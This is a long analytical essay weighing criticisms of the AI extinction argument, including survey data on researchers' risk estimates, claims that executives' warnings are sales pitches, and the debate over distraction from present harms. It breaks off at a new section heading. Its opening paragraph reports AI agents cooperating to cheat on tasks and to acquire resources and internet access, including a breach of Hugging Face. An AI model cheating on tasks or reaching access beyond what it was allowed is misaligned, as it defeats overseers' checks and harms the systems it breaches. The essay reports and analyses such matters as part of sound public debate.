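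Chilson's point about the definition is fair, but his description of AI agents was wrong. The conventional software around an agent mostly passes messages and runs commands, while the trained model chooses what to do next. This soon became obvious. In a post marking the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described how groups of OpenAI's agents had spent the summer cooperating to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. The breach of Hugging Face resulted from the same episode. The agents' behaviour doesn't prove that a more capable system would want anything fatal to humans, but Chilson can no longer rely on the claim that such systems cannot act.

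Chilson also argued, against premise 3, that markets, societies and ecosystems are too complex for any intelligence to predict and control. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in the newsletter Understanding AI, made much the same point and called chess a poor model for real-world conflict. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could manage an election or a war the way Stockfish manages a chessboard. It is less reassuring about a virus, because someone who releases a pathogen does not need to foresee how society will react. The fictional plot in the middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on engineered disease.

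Other reviewers complained more about the writing than about any premise. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work and thought its premises were not fully explained. In her *Washington Post* review, which the Las Vegas Review-Journal ran as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, Grace Byron called the book's instructions vague. Watkins discussed Yudkowsky more than the argument. He traced Yudkowsky's fear of AI to a fear of death and to the loss of his brother in 2004, but this doesn't show whether the fear of AI is justified, and Watkins admitted, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all". He also wrongly said that the authors had toned down their proposals for the book. According to Chilson, they would ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced GPUs without oversight, make AI research a crime, and have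 an international coalition destroy rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war.

### Does a monstrous remedy discredit the argument?

Yudkowsky predicts that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and he separately recommends shutting AI development down. The recommendation may be horrifying, and even wrong, without the prediction being false. The AEI writers relied on the feeling, which many readers will share, that anyone who reaches such a conclusion must have gone wrong earlier. Chilson understood that the two claims need separate answers. He called the proposals "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and then argued separately that the prediction was wrong too.

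A critic could argue that airstrikes would be justified if the prediction were true, and that because they are not justified, the prediction is false. The argument is valid, but its first premise is doubtful, because someone can believe the prediction and still oppose airstrikes, perhaps because they would fail or because a less dangerous policy might work. The second premise is circular, because most people are sure that bombing a foreign data centre would be wrong only on the assumption that it is not about to kill them, which is the point in dispute.

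A more modest version of the reply is that readers who cannot judge the technical argument have to decide how far to trust the people making it, and a reckless recommendation is some evidence of poor judgement. Ball, for instance, noticed that the authors often admit to stepping outside their expertise but make confident recommendations anyway. That is a reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's word, but it has no bearing on the same argument when other people make it, including those who reject airstrikes.

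The objection is much stronger as a claim that the policy would do more harm than good. Yudkowsky invited critics to argue that his treaty was "not worth its cost in force", and VICE came close to doing so, saying that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy would probably cause. Whether the policy is worth it depends on the probabilities. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill four of the eight billion people alive, and that an enforced ban would halve the risk of extinction. If that risk is 1 per cent, the ban saves 40 million lives on average, and it does more harm than good if it raises the chance of nuclear war by more than one percentage point. If the risk is 50 per cent, the ban saves two billion lives on average, and would be worth even a large added chance of war. The calculation leaves out future generations, who strengthen the case for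 a ban, and the benefits of AI, which weaken it. One of the LessWrong readers argued more crudely that nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were 1 per cent and support them if it were 50 per cent.

A critic who thinks the risk is small therefore has good grounds for rejecting the airstrikes, but still has to argue that the risk is small. Philip Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article for *Prospect*, that the real counter-argument concerned the framing of the debate and not the probabilities. That may be a fair comment on how the AI industry talks, but it can't settle whether a ban is worth the danger of war.

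James Ball's doubts about diplomacy apply even if the risk of extinction is high. He pointed out that the book's plan requires the great powers to trust one another to keep their promises, and China to accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Yudkowsky had partly answered this in 2023 by arguing that countries should announce in advance exactly what they would bomb, because wars start when one side misjudges what the other will tolerate. A clear threat from the United States and China together might well deter a small country without anyone having to carry it out. But he wanted the policy to hold even if Russia stayed outside the agreement and promised to answer any strike with nuclear weapons. In that case the ban could cause a nuclear war without preventing the AI, since Russia could build another data centre. Yudkowsky himself did not expect governments to adopt the policy.

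## Are AI executives' extinction warnings a sales pitch or a bid for favourable rules?

Yudkowsky worked for a non-profit institute and had no AI product to sell, but several people who signed the extinction statement two months after his essay did. The signatories called in a single sentence for reducing the risk to be "a global priority", but gave no probability, mechanism or proposed law.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research behind today's AI. The third, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did, so the heads of three leading labs were publicly warning that the technology they were building might kill everyone.

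According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the statement "openly regulatory interference". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, pointed out that some of the people who signed the 2023 warnings had the power to stop the work themselves.

### Olson's column of June 2023

Parmy Olson voiced this suspicion in a newspaper column within about a week. She argued that talk of extinction was "great news for leading AI companies" because it distracted people from rules that could hurt those companies, and because fear makes the product look powerful. If a technology might one day wipe out humanity, she wrote, "doesn't that just illustrate how powerfully it could impact your business today?" She thought vagueness helped, because people who hear about an unspecified catastrophe imagine an AI with unlimited abilities. She called it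 "a masterful marketing ploy".

Her example was DeepMind. More than a decade earlier, its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had talked openly about the existential danger of AI while successfully raising money from investors such as Peter Thiel. The warning did not put Thiel off, but he was an unusual investor. He was already donating to Yudkowsky's institute, and Hassabis had met him through a conference it organised. He may also have invested despite the danger because the technology could become very powerful. One investor who already cared about the subject tells us little about how a bank or a hospital chooses its software.

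Olson also asked why these companies would build their technology if they believed there was even a tiny chance it could end civilisation. She thought building it conflicted with longtermism, a view popular among AI builders that gives great weight to the far future and holds that even a small risk of extinction should be a major priority.

### Four separate claims

The charge that the warnings are a sales pitch contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

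- **Warnings of extinction raise sales or investment.** A critic would need a comparison, for example between investors who hear about the danger and investors who hear only about what the product can do.
- **Executives give the warnings in order to raise money.** Internal messages could show this, or a gap between what executives say in public and what they say in private.
- **Executives give the warnings to win rules that shut out rivals.** Their lobbying should then favour laws that burden small competitors more than their own companies.
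- **The warnings are therefore false.** This needs evidence about AI itself.

Olson makes at least three of these claims in her column. Her DeepMind story is about the effect of a warning, her word "ploy" implies an intention, and she called the idea of an extinction threat "on the face of it" ludicrous. She offered some evidence of the effect, less of the intention and almost none that the threat is false.

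The claim about effect has remained the most popular, and it is the easiest to believe. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, made only this claim in his Fortune guest commentary, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). He wrote that the risks can be real and the warnings can still be advertising, "intentional or not". He reasoned that companies worth a trillion dollars need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction.

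But Serazio's own research suggests that companies see little commercial value in fear. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials showed people using AI to organise book clubs and write fan letters. If fear of death sold subscriptions, some of them would presumably have used it. The warnings might still work on investors, who care more than customers do about how powerful future models will be. But executives can promise investors very powerful models without warning of extinction.

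Hype usually means promising more than the product delivers, and by that definition the labs' leaders have been fairly restrained. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while AI researchers, the public and people with excellent forecasting records had all expected too little. Todd had an interest in the result, since critics had accused him of believing the executives' hype. His comparison also covers only AI's capabilities, so it can't show that the executives are right about extinction.

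### "Doom trolling" and the columns of 2026

In a *New York Times* guest essay in June 2026, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, gave the charge a new name, "doom trolling". The essay was titled *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, and he defined the term as solemnly describing the harm one's products will do while acting helpless to prevent it. He was responding to a report on recursive self-improvement in which Anthropic's staff wrote that slowing down would be good if it were possible, but that the company would have to keep going as long as less cautious developers did.

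Newport argued that if the companies believe their warnings, they are morally obliged to stop developing AI at once and to lobby for everyone else to stop. If they don't, he said, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders, perhaps because they are preparing to sell shares to the public or want to attract engineers who share such fears. He called both possibilities monstrous. To show how strange the companies' behaviour was, he imagined Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it.

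The Ford comparison leaves out the reason the labs give for continuing. Ford could protect its customers from its dangerous trucks by no longer making them, but Anthropic's customers would still die if Anthropic stopped and a rival built an AI that killed everyone. A third explanation is that the executives believe the warnings and think the world is safer with them in the race. Suppose the head of a lab thinks the chance of extinction is 20 per cent if careless companies lead and 15 per cent if his own does. Both figures are horrifying, but by his own estimates he should build the technology.

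Richard Seymour gave roughly this explanation in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), writing that "The risk is the justification" for building. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar hope at DeepMind, that safety-conscious leaders could gather the best researchers in one place and take their time checking the work. That hope ended when OpenAI's founders started a competitor in 2015, partly because they feared what Google would do with DeepMind. This history is a good reason to distrust such reasoning. Each new lab that joins the race to make it safer also speeds it up, and it is very convenient for executives to believe that their own company should lead.

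Newport anticipated the excuse and answered that someone else's possible wrongdoing does not give a company "the moral right to do something similar". He praised the biotech industry for seeking limits in the 1990s instead of rushing to clone humans. This is a serious criticism of how the labs behave. But Newport and Olson also treat the fact that the labs keep building AI as a sign that the executives don't mean what they say. It is weak evidence of that, because people often keep doing things they believe are dangerous.

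Newport's dilemma leaves open whether AI is dangerous. He addressed that question in *Dear AI Companies*, a post on his website, where he assured readers "as a computer scientist" that companies can build revolutionary products on today's generative AI without any fear of moving towards existential harm. He gave no argument for this, and Hinton and Bengio, who are also computer scientists, take the risk seriously.

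After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, more writers made this criticism. Coxon had tried to pre-empt it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and added that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. If he is right, they are more worried in private than they admit in public, which is the opposite of what the critics' argument requires.

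Mark O'Connell, whose 2017 book *To Be a Machine* described people who hope to merge with technology, was unpersuaded by the extinction warnings. His *Irish Times* column of 19 September, *For 10 years, I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026), connected apocalyptic ideas to "a viciously recursive AI hype cycle" and to the industry's need for capital. These claims are about what the ideas do for the industry, so they could be true even if everyone who spreads the ideas is sincere.

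Seymour said explicitly that he did not doubt that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger believed what they said. He used the term "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Unlike most writers who make the charge, Seymour also argued that the warnings are mistaken. He disputed premise 2, that AI may pursue goals nobody intended, arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. This proves less than he wanted, because the doom argument requires only that an AI act as if it had a harmful goal, whether or not it has an inner life, just as a thermostat with a faulty setting will still overheat a house.

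### Are researchers outside the companies equally worried?

Scott Alexander gave the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on 15 October 2026, where he called all these stories "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

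For the first, Alexander relied mainly on a survey that Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has run four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the answers to the 2024 edition, all from people who had published at leading AI venues. He reported that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and that 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

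The 2023 edition was larger. According to AI Impacts, the organisers wrote to every author at six leading venues whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied, or about 15 per cent. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they took part. The organisers paid respondents and randomly assigned them one of several wordings of the extinction question.

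*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the broadest wording of the survey question, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, which is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. According to the survey's published report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

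*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* appeared in Scientific American. The survey's obvious weakness is that 85 per cent of those invited did not reply. Half of those who answered put the risk at 5 per cent or more, but they make up only about 7 or 8 per cent of everyone invited. If people worried about extinction were far more likely to reply, the median could be badly misleading. This kind of selection can have a large effect. Before a public event at Harvard on AI's existential risk began, people who had chosen to attend answered an adapted version of the question, and their median was between 40 and 60 per cent.

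AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this worry well. Some respondents had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so they probably didn't join out of concern about extinction. Their median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5 per cent. Industry researchers and academics both had medians of at least 5 per cent. The overall median was the same in 2016, years before ChatGPT existed, so the executives' warnings of 2023 can't have produced it.

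The survey therefore makes it very hard to argue that AI companies invented the worry for commercial reasons. But it doesn't show that outside experts are "just as concerned" as the insiders who make headlines. Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The typical researcher gave 5 per cent with no time limit, and that figure includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

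Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than lab staff that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample is small, and the interviewers chose whom to approach.

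Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier model development.

Alexander's examples vary in strength. Bengio is a good one, because he has spent his career at a university. Hinton is weaker, because he worked at Google for about ten years before he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. Alexander also listed people who left the labs to warn about them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Former employees are still influenced by the culture in which they formed their views, but they no longer gain from a higher share price, and some gave up a lot of money.

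### What the executives believed before they had companies

Alexander's second reason concerns intention. He linked to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the danger from superhuman AI. At the time, Amodei did not work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast interview, while employed at OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race and hoped that the companies could learn to cooperate.

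That year Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" The story helps Amodei's case, because even a colleague eager to raise money did not see his plan as a way to do it. It reflects less well on OpenAI, where at least one leader apparently judged safety proposals by how much money they would bring in.

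Altman's record is similar to Amodei's. He wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Olson's DeepMind story also partly supports Alexander, because Hassabis and Legg were discussing the danger long before they had anything to sell to the public, though they were already asking for investment.

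These records are strong evidence against the idea that executives made up their fears to sell chatbots, but they don't rule out a subtler commercial explanation. Investors may have favoured founders whose beliefs made the technology sound momentous. Those founders would be sincere, but their warnings would be prominent partly because investors had funded them. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, from late 2023, comes close to this position. It grants that people may fear extinction in good faith, but accuses companies with plenty to gain of raising those people's profile.

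The timing of the latest warnings does not settle the question either. Executives became more alarmed in 2026 as their companies prepared to sell shares, as a critic would expect, but their models were also becoming far more capable, which would explain the alarm if it were sincere.

### What the companies lobbied for

The most specific charge is that companies warn of extinction to obtain rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made this charge in autumn 2023. He called licences for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea" and said that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, told TheWrap that the doomers might be helping big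 companies unintentionally. Newport noted that by 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and AI adviser, was accusing Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture.

The suspicion that AI executives wanted favourable rules had some basis in 2023. Two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI might well have gained from such a rule, although Altman also told the senators that it should not burden small companies and open-source developers.

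OpenAI's later conduct fits the theory badly. Within days of his testimony, Altman threatened to "cease operating" in the European Union because of its AI Act, as Olson reported in the same column, though Altman soon withdrew the threat. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, although the bill applied mainly to developers spending more than $100 million on a model. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous". A company that wanted licensing to shut out start-ups should have welcomed such a requirement. OpenAI's record looks more like ordinary self-interest, with executives supporting regulation while it is remote and resisting it when a law might pass.

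Anthropic is a better candidate for the capture theory, because it has issued more warnings and supported more laws. After winning amendments to SB 1047, it told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed a milder successor, SB 53. A sincere company would do this, but a calculating one might too, so the test is whom the rules burden. Both bills placed their main duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and left most start-ups alone. That counts against Sacks's accusation, though a company might still back a light law on itself in the hope that heavier ones on everyone would follow.

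What happened to Anthropic in 2026 supports Alexander's third reason, that the plot would be a stupid one. In April, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly because the model could find and exploit software flaws. When it released versions with safeguards in June, the Trump administration cited national security and put the models on an export-control list, and Anthropic had to disable access for a time. Newport took this as the government calling Anthropic's bluff. Whether or not it was bluffing, Anthropic had talked most about danger and lost the use of its best products, at least temporarily, while quieter rivals kept theirs. Newport also warned that companies' reports on the dangers of their models might be used against them in court.

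Companies with dangerous products have usually kept quiet for these reasons. A reader commenting on Newport's website pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and worked hard to hide them. But companies sometimes follow stupid strategies, and a warning that attracts investors this year can still lead to lawsuits later. Alexander's argument makes a deliberate plot less likely but doesn't rule it out.

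### When a motive counts as evidence

Even if all the accusations about money and lobbying were true, they would not show that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. A salesman who profits from selling smoke alarms may still be right that a house is on fire. Philip Ball comes close to the fallacy in his *Prospect* article, which presents extinction by AI as a story that the industry itself has imposed.

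A speaker's motive is fair evidence when the listener has to rely on the speaker's word. Most newspaper readers cannot check a technical argument about AI, so they have good reason to ask what an executive gains by frightening them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. A disinterested expert would warn of the danger 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not, so the expert's warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 17 per cent. An executive who profits from fear might give the warning 80 per cent of the time whether or not the danger were real, in which case it should leave the estimate at 5 per cent.

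So a bad motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it gives the reader no reason to put the risk below 5 per cent. It would do so only if executives were more likely to warn of extinction when AI is safe than when it is dangerous, and none of these writers has argued that they are. The motive also matters less when people who don't share it make the same claim, as Bengio and many of the surveyed academics do.

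The same test applies to people who deny the danger. Alexander pointed out that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Tan and Sacks invest in start-ups that strict rules could hurt. Their interests are a reason not to accept reassurance on their word alone, but, like Amodei's shares in Anthropic, they are not evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

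## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Warnings of extinction could help AI companies even if the warnings did not increase sales. In her June 2023 column, Olson argued that people who worry about a distant apocalypse put less pressure on companies over what their products are doing now.

The pressure Olson had in mind included the European Union's AI Act, which was about to go to a vote and would force OpenAI to disclose any copyrighted material it had used to develop ChatGPT. An advocacy group had asked the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, to investigate OpenAI and hold it to the agency's standard that AI should be "transparent, explainable [and] fair". Olson also wrote that Google had fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had warned in a paper that large language models could be biased against minorities, and that Microsoft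 and Twitter had dismantled their AI ethics teams. The result, she wrote, was "a crisis of funding and attention" for AI ethics research.

The job losses are poor evidence of distraction, because they came too early. Gebru and Mitchell had left Google by early 2021. Brian Merchant mentioned the firing of ethics teams in his Los Angeles Times column the week the pause letter appeared, so that spring's warnings can't have caused the firings. A simpler explanation, given in Olson's column, is that the researchers kept finding problems with their employers' business models. Some outside funders also became more generous. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was more than twice the five-year grant it gave the group in 2021.

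Other regular columnists made the same complaint. Merchant wrote that hand-wringing about an all-powerful AI tends to obscure nearer concerns, such as copywriters and artists whose work loses its value. Malik (2023), in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, described the case of Randal Quran Reid, a black man who spent six days in jail after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief. Police in Georgia had arrested him on warrants from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Malik thought such cases belonged at the centre of the AI debate and that "fantasy fears" helped to hide them. He added that fear of machines also hides the people responsible, such as the officers who accepted the match without question. On the right, Toby Young ended his May 2026 column, which The Spectator Australia carried, by calling films about AI doom "an unhelpful distraction" from the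 danger that AI in policing poses to civil rights.

These columnists showed that present harms are real, but they gave little evidence that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from them. Both subjects could have gained attention at once. Calling extinction a distraction also assumes that it is the less important subject. If AI had even a few per cent chance of killing everyone, it would be sensible to move some attention from copyright to extinction. Malik and Young both think the danger is remote, so their complaint is consistent, but someone who accepts the doom argument could call copyright the distraction.

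Whether attention has moved is a factual matter, and the answer could differ for readers, newspapers and legislators.

### Readers' concern

The best evidence on readers comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

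Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms and another about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

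The extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about extinction. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with people who read nothing.

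| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to measure it | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The rise of 0.18 in February is the only figure in the table that passed the corrected test, and it is evidence against the claim. Participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

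This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants can rate every danger highly but have limited time to read articles or support campaigns. They also saw only five headlines in one sitting, far fewer than people see over years of news. The control group read nothing, so the figures in the table can't show what readers miss when a story about extinction replaces one about facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly takes the result as evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

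### Space in the news

Extinction stories make up a small part of what the press prints about the dangers of AI, which suggests that they haven't crowded out the rest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is based on 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7 per cent of them mentioned existential risks. Half covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and a third covered legal matters and rights. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent. Of the five other categories in the comparison, only environmental damage, at just under 2 per cent, got less coverage than extinction.

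These figures are rough. GPT-4o, the AI model that sorted the articles, scored only 0.60 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human coders. The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they identified, often because of paywalls, so paywalled newspapers are probably under-represented.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and uses a different set of categories, which got a much better score of 0.90. Of the American articles, 37 per cent reported socioeconomic and environmental harms, 31 per cent malicious use and 20 per cent discrimination and toxic content. Another 20 per cent fell into a category that combines ordinary malfunctions with AI escaping human control. Rogue AI therefore got no more coverage than discrimination, even if every article in that category was about it. Left-leaning American outlets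 also reported the kind of case Malik wanted people to discuss, including the wrongful arrest of a woman eight months pregnant after facial recognition software flagged her as a carjacking suspect.

An average over nearly three years could hide a few months in which extinction dominated. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) examined the period when the argument became prominent, comparing articles from 18 popular news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. The number of articles about AI in their sample rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share containing language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, which means such articles increased from about 50 a month to nearly 380.

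They then read 400 of the sentences about danger. The share describing vague or very broad threats roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent according to one of the two people who classified the sentences. Olson had complained about this vagueness. But specific present harms, such as AI-assisted fraud and abuse, contributed more to the increase in alarm. When total coverage grows sixfold, vague threats can take a larger share while every other danger also gets far more coverage. Any news that the new articles displaced was mostly about subjects other than AI. However, the sample ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it includes the reaction to the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the statement.

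None of these counts measures prominence, and ten short items about biased software may get less notice than one front-page story about human extinction.

### Legislators' time

Both official actions that Olson mentioned went ahead. The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI in July 2023, a month after her column. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 with a weaker form of the copyright rule, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *AI Law Center* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Orrick, reports that European negotiators later agreed to change and simplify parts of the Act before most of it took effect. Companies may well gain from the changes, but a wish for simpler rules explains them better than fear of extinction does.

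The critics' best example in the United States was the set of commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. In a guest essay for Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained that these "toothless voluntary commitments" hinted at apocalyptic threats and neglected real ones. That October, though, Biden signed an executive order that also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

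*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites the order as evidence against the distraction claim. It also cites California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. The opposite result would have been more likely if talk of extinction had dominated the legislative agenda. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the laws are a matter of public record.

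State legislatures have continued to address present harms. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports that states enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, and that the frontier safety laws in California and New York attracted the most headlines. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted another 109 by 1 July 2026, slightly behind the previous year's pace. Illinois became the third state with a frontier law that year, but Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) names chatbots, children and high-risk uses as the main focus of state legislation.

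The totals overstate the pressure on companies, which was Olson's concern. Only 28 of the 144 laws in 2025 placed specific duties on private developers or on businesses that use AI, and most of those were narrow. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) found that broad laws on the European model had become even rarer, as states wrote separate bills for health care, employment and other fields. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI at all, which is a more obvious obstacle to stronger laws than talk of extinction, though such talk may also have played a part.

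The distraction claim is stronger for diplomacy. Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 concentrated on extreme risks, and it had only two days to cover its agenda. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it with climate summits, which put global warming ahead of local problems such as habitat loss. The comparison is only partly convincing, since disinformation and copyright disputes cross borders too. The summit gave less time to present harms, but it passed no laws, so the practical loss is hard to identify.

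### Measures that serve both concerns

Some measures would help with both kinds of danger, as Olson concedes in her column. She asked how people could control future AI if today's systems are opaque and nobody has the expertise to examine them. She wrote that looking closely at AI now puts humans "in a stronger position to prevent a catastrophic event". An auditor who can find out why a model rejects loan applications from black customers has some of the skills and access needed to find out whether a model is deceiving its developers.

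Many of the people who warned of extinction wanted the same thing. The signatories of the pause letter had asked for outside audits and legal liability two months before Olson wrote. Her complaint fits the one-sentence extinction statement much better, because that statement proposed no measures. When a *Nature* editorial made the distraction claim, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asking why people shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise rejects a sharp boundary between research on catastrophes and research on other harms.

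The overlap has limits. The frontier laws in California and New York require developers to write and share safety reports, but an artist can't learn from a report on catastrophic risk whether a company trained its model on her drawings. Swoboda and colleagues admit that priorities can conflict, because removing bias and toxic material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

In *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, Malik (2024) pointed out that OpenAI kept ChatGPT's inner workings hidden and that its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, justified the secrecy by saying that malicious people could use the technology to cause great harm. Malik called this a shield from scrutiny. His example supports Olson's suspicion better than any of her own, because OpenAI did cite danger as a reason to disclose less. But the danger could also be real, since published details of a powerful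 model might help someone misuse it. Outside auditors could examine such a model confidentially, although the public would then have to trust them.

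## Is the doom argument untestable, and do calm markets count against it?

Some critics doubt that any evidence could settle whether warnings of human extinction from AI are true. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false, as a single black swan would refute "every swan is white". The claim that "AI will one day kill everyone" is not falsifiable, because however long people survive, the day could still lie ahead.

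The opposite claim, that AI will never kill everyone, is hardly easier to test, because the only event that could refute it would leave no one alive to observe it. Forecasts with dates are easier to check. A prediction that everyone will be dead by the end of 2030 will be wrong if anyone is alive on 1 January 2031. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade is harder to check, because survival would be the likelier outcome even if the estimate were right.

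People who call the doom argument untestable may mean that it fits whatever happens, that nobody has put it into a formal model whose assumptions others can examine, or that its believers won't bet money on it. Tyler Cowen has pressed the last two complaints hardest. In a March 2023 essay, he also denied that arguing about the question in detail was useful.

### Does the argument fit whatever happens?

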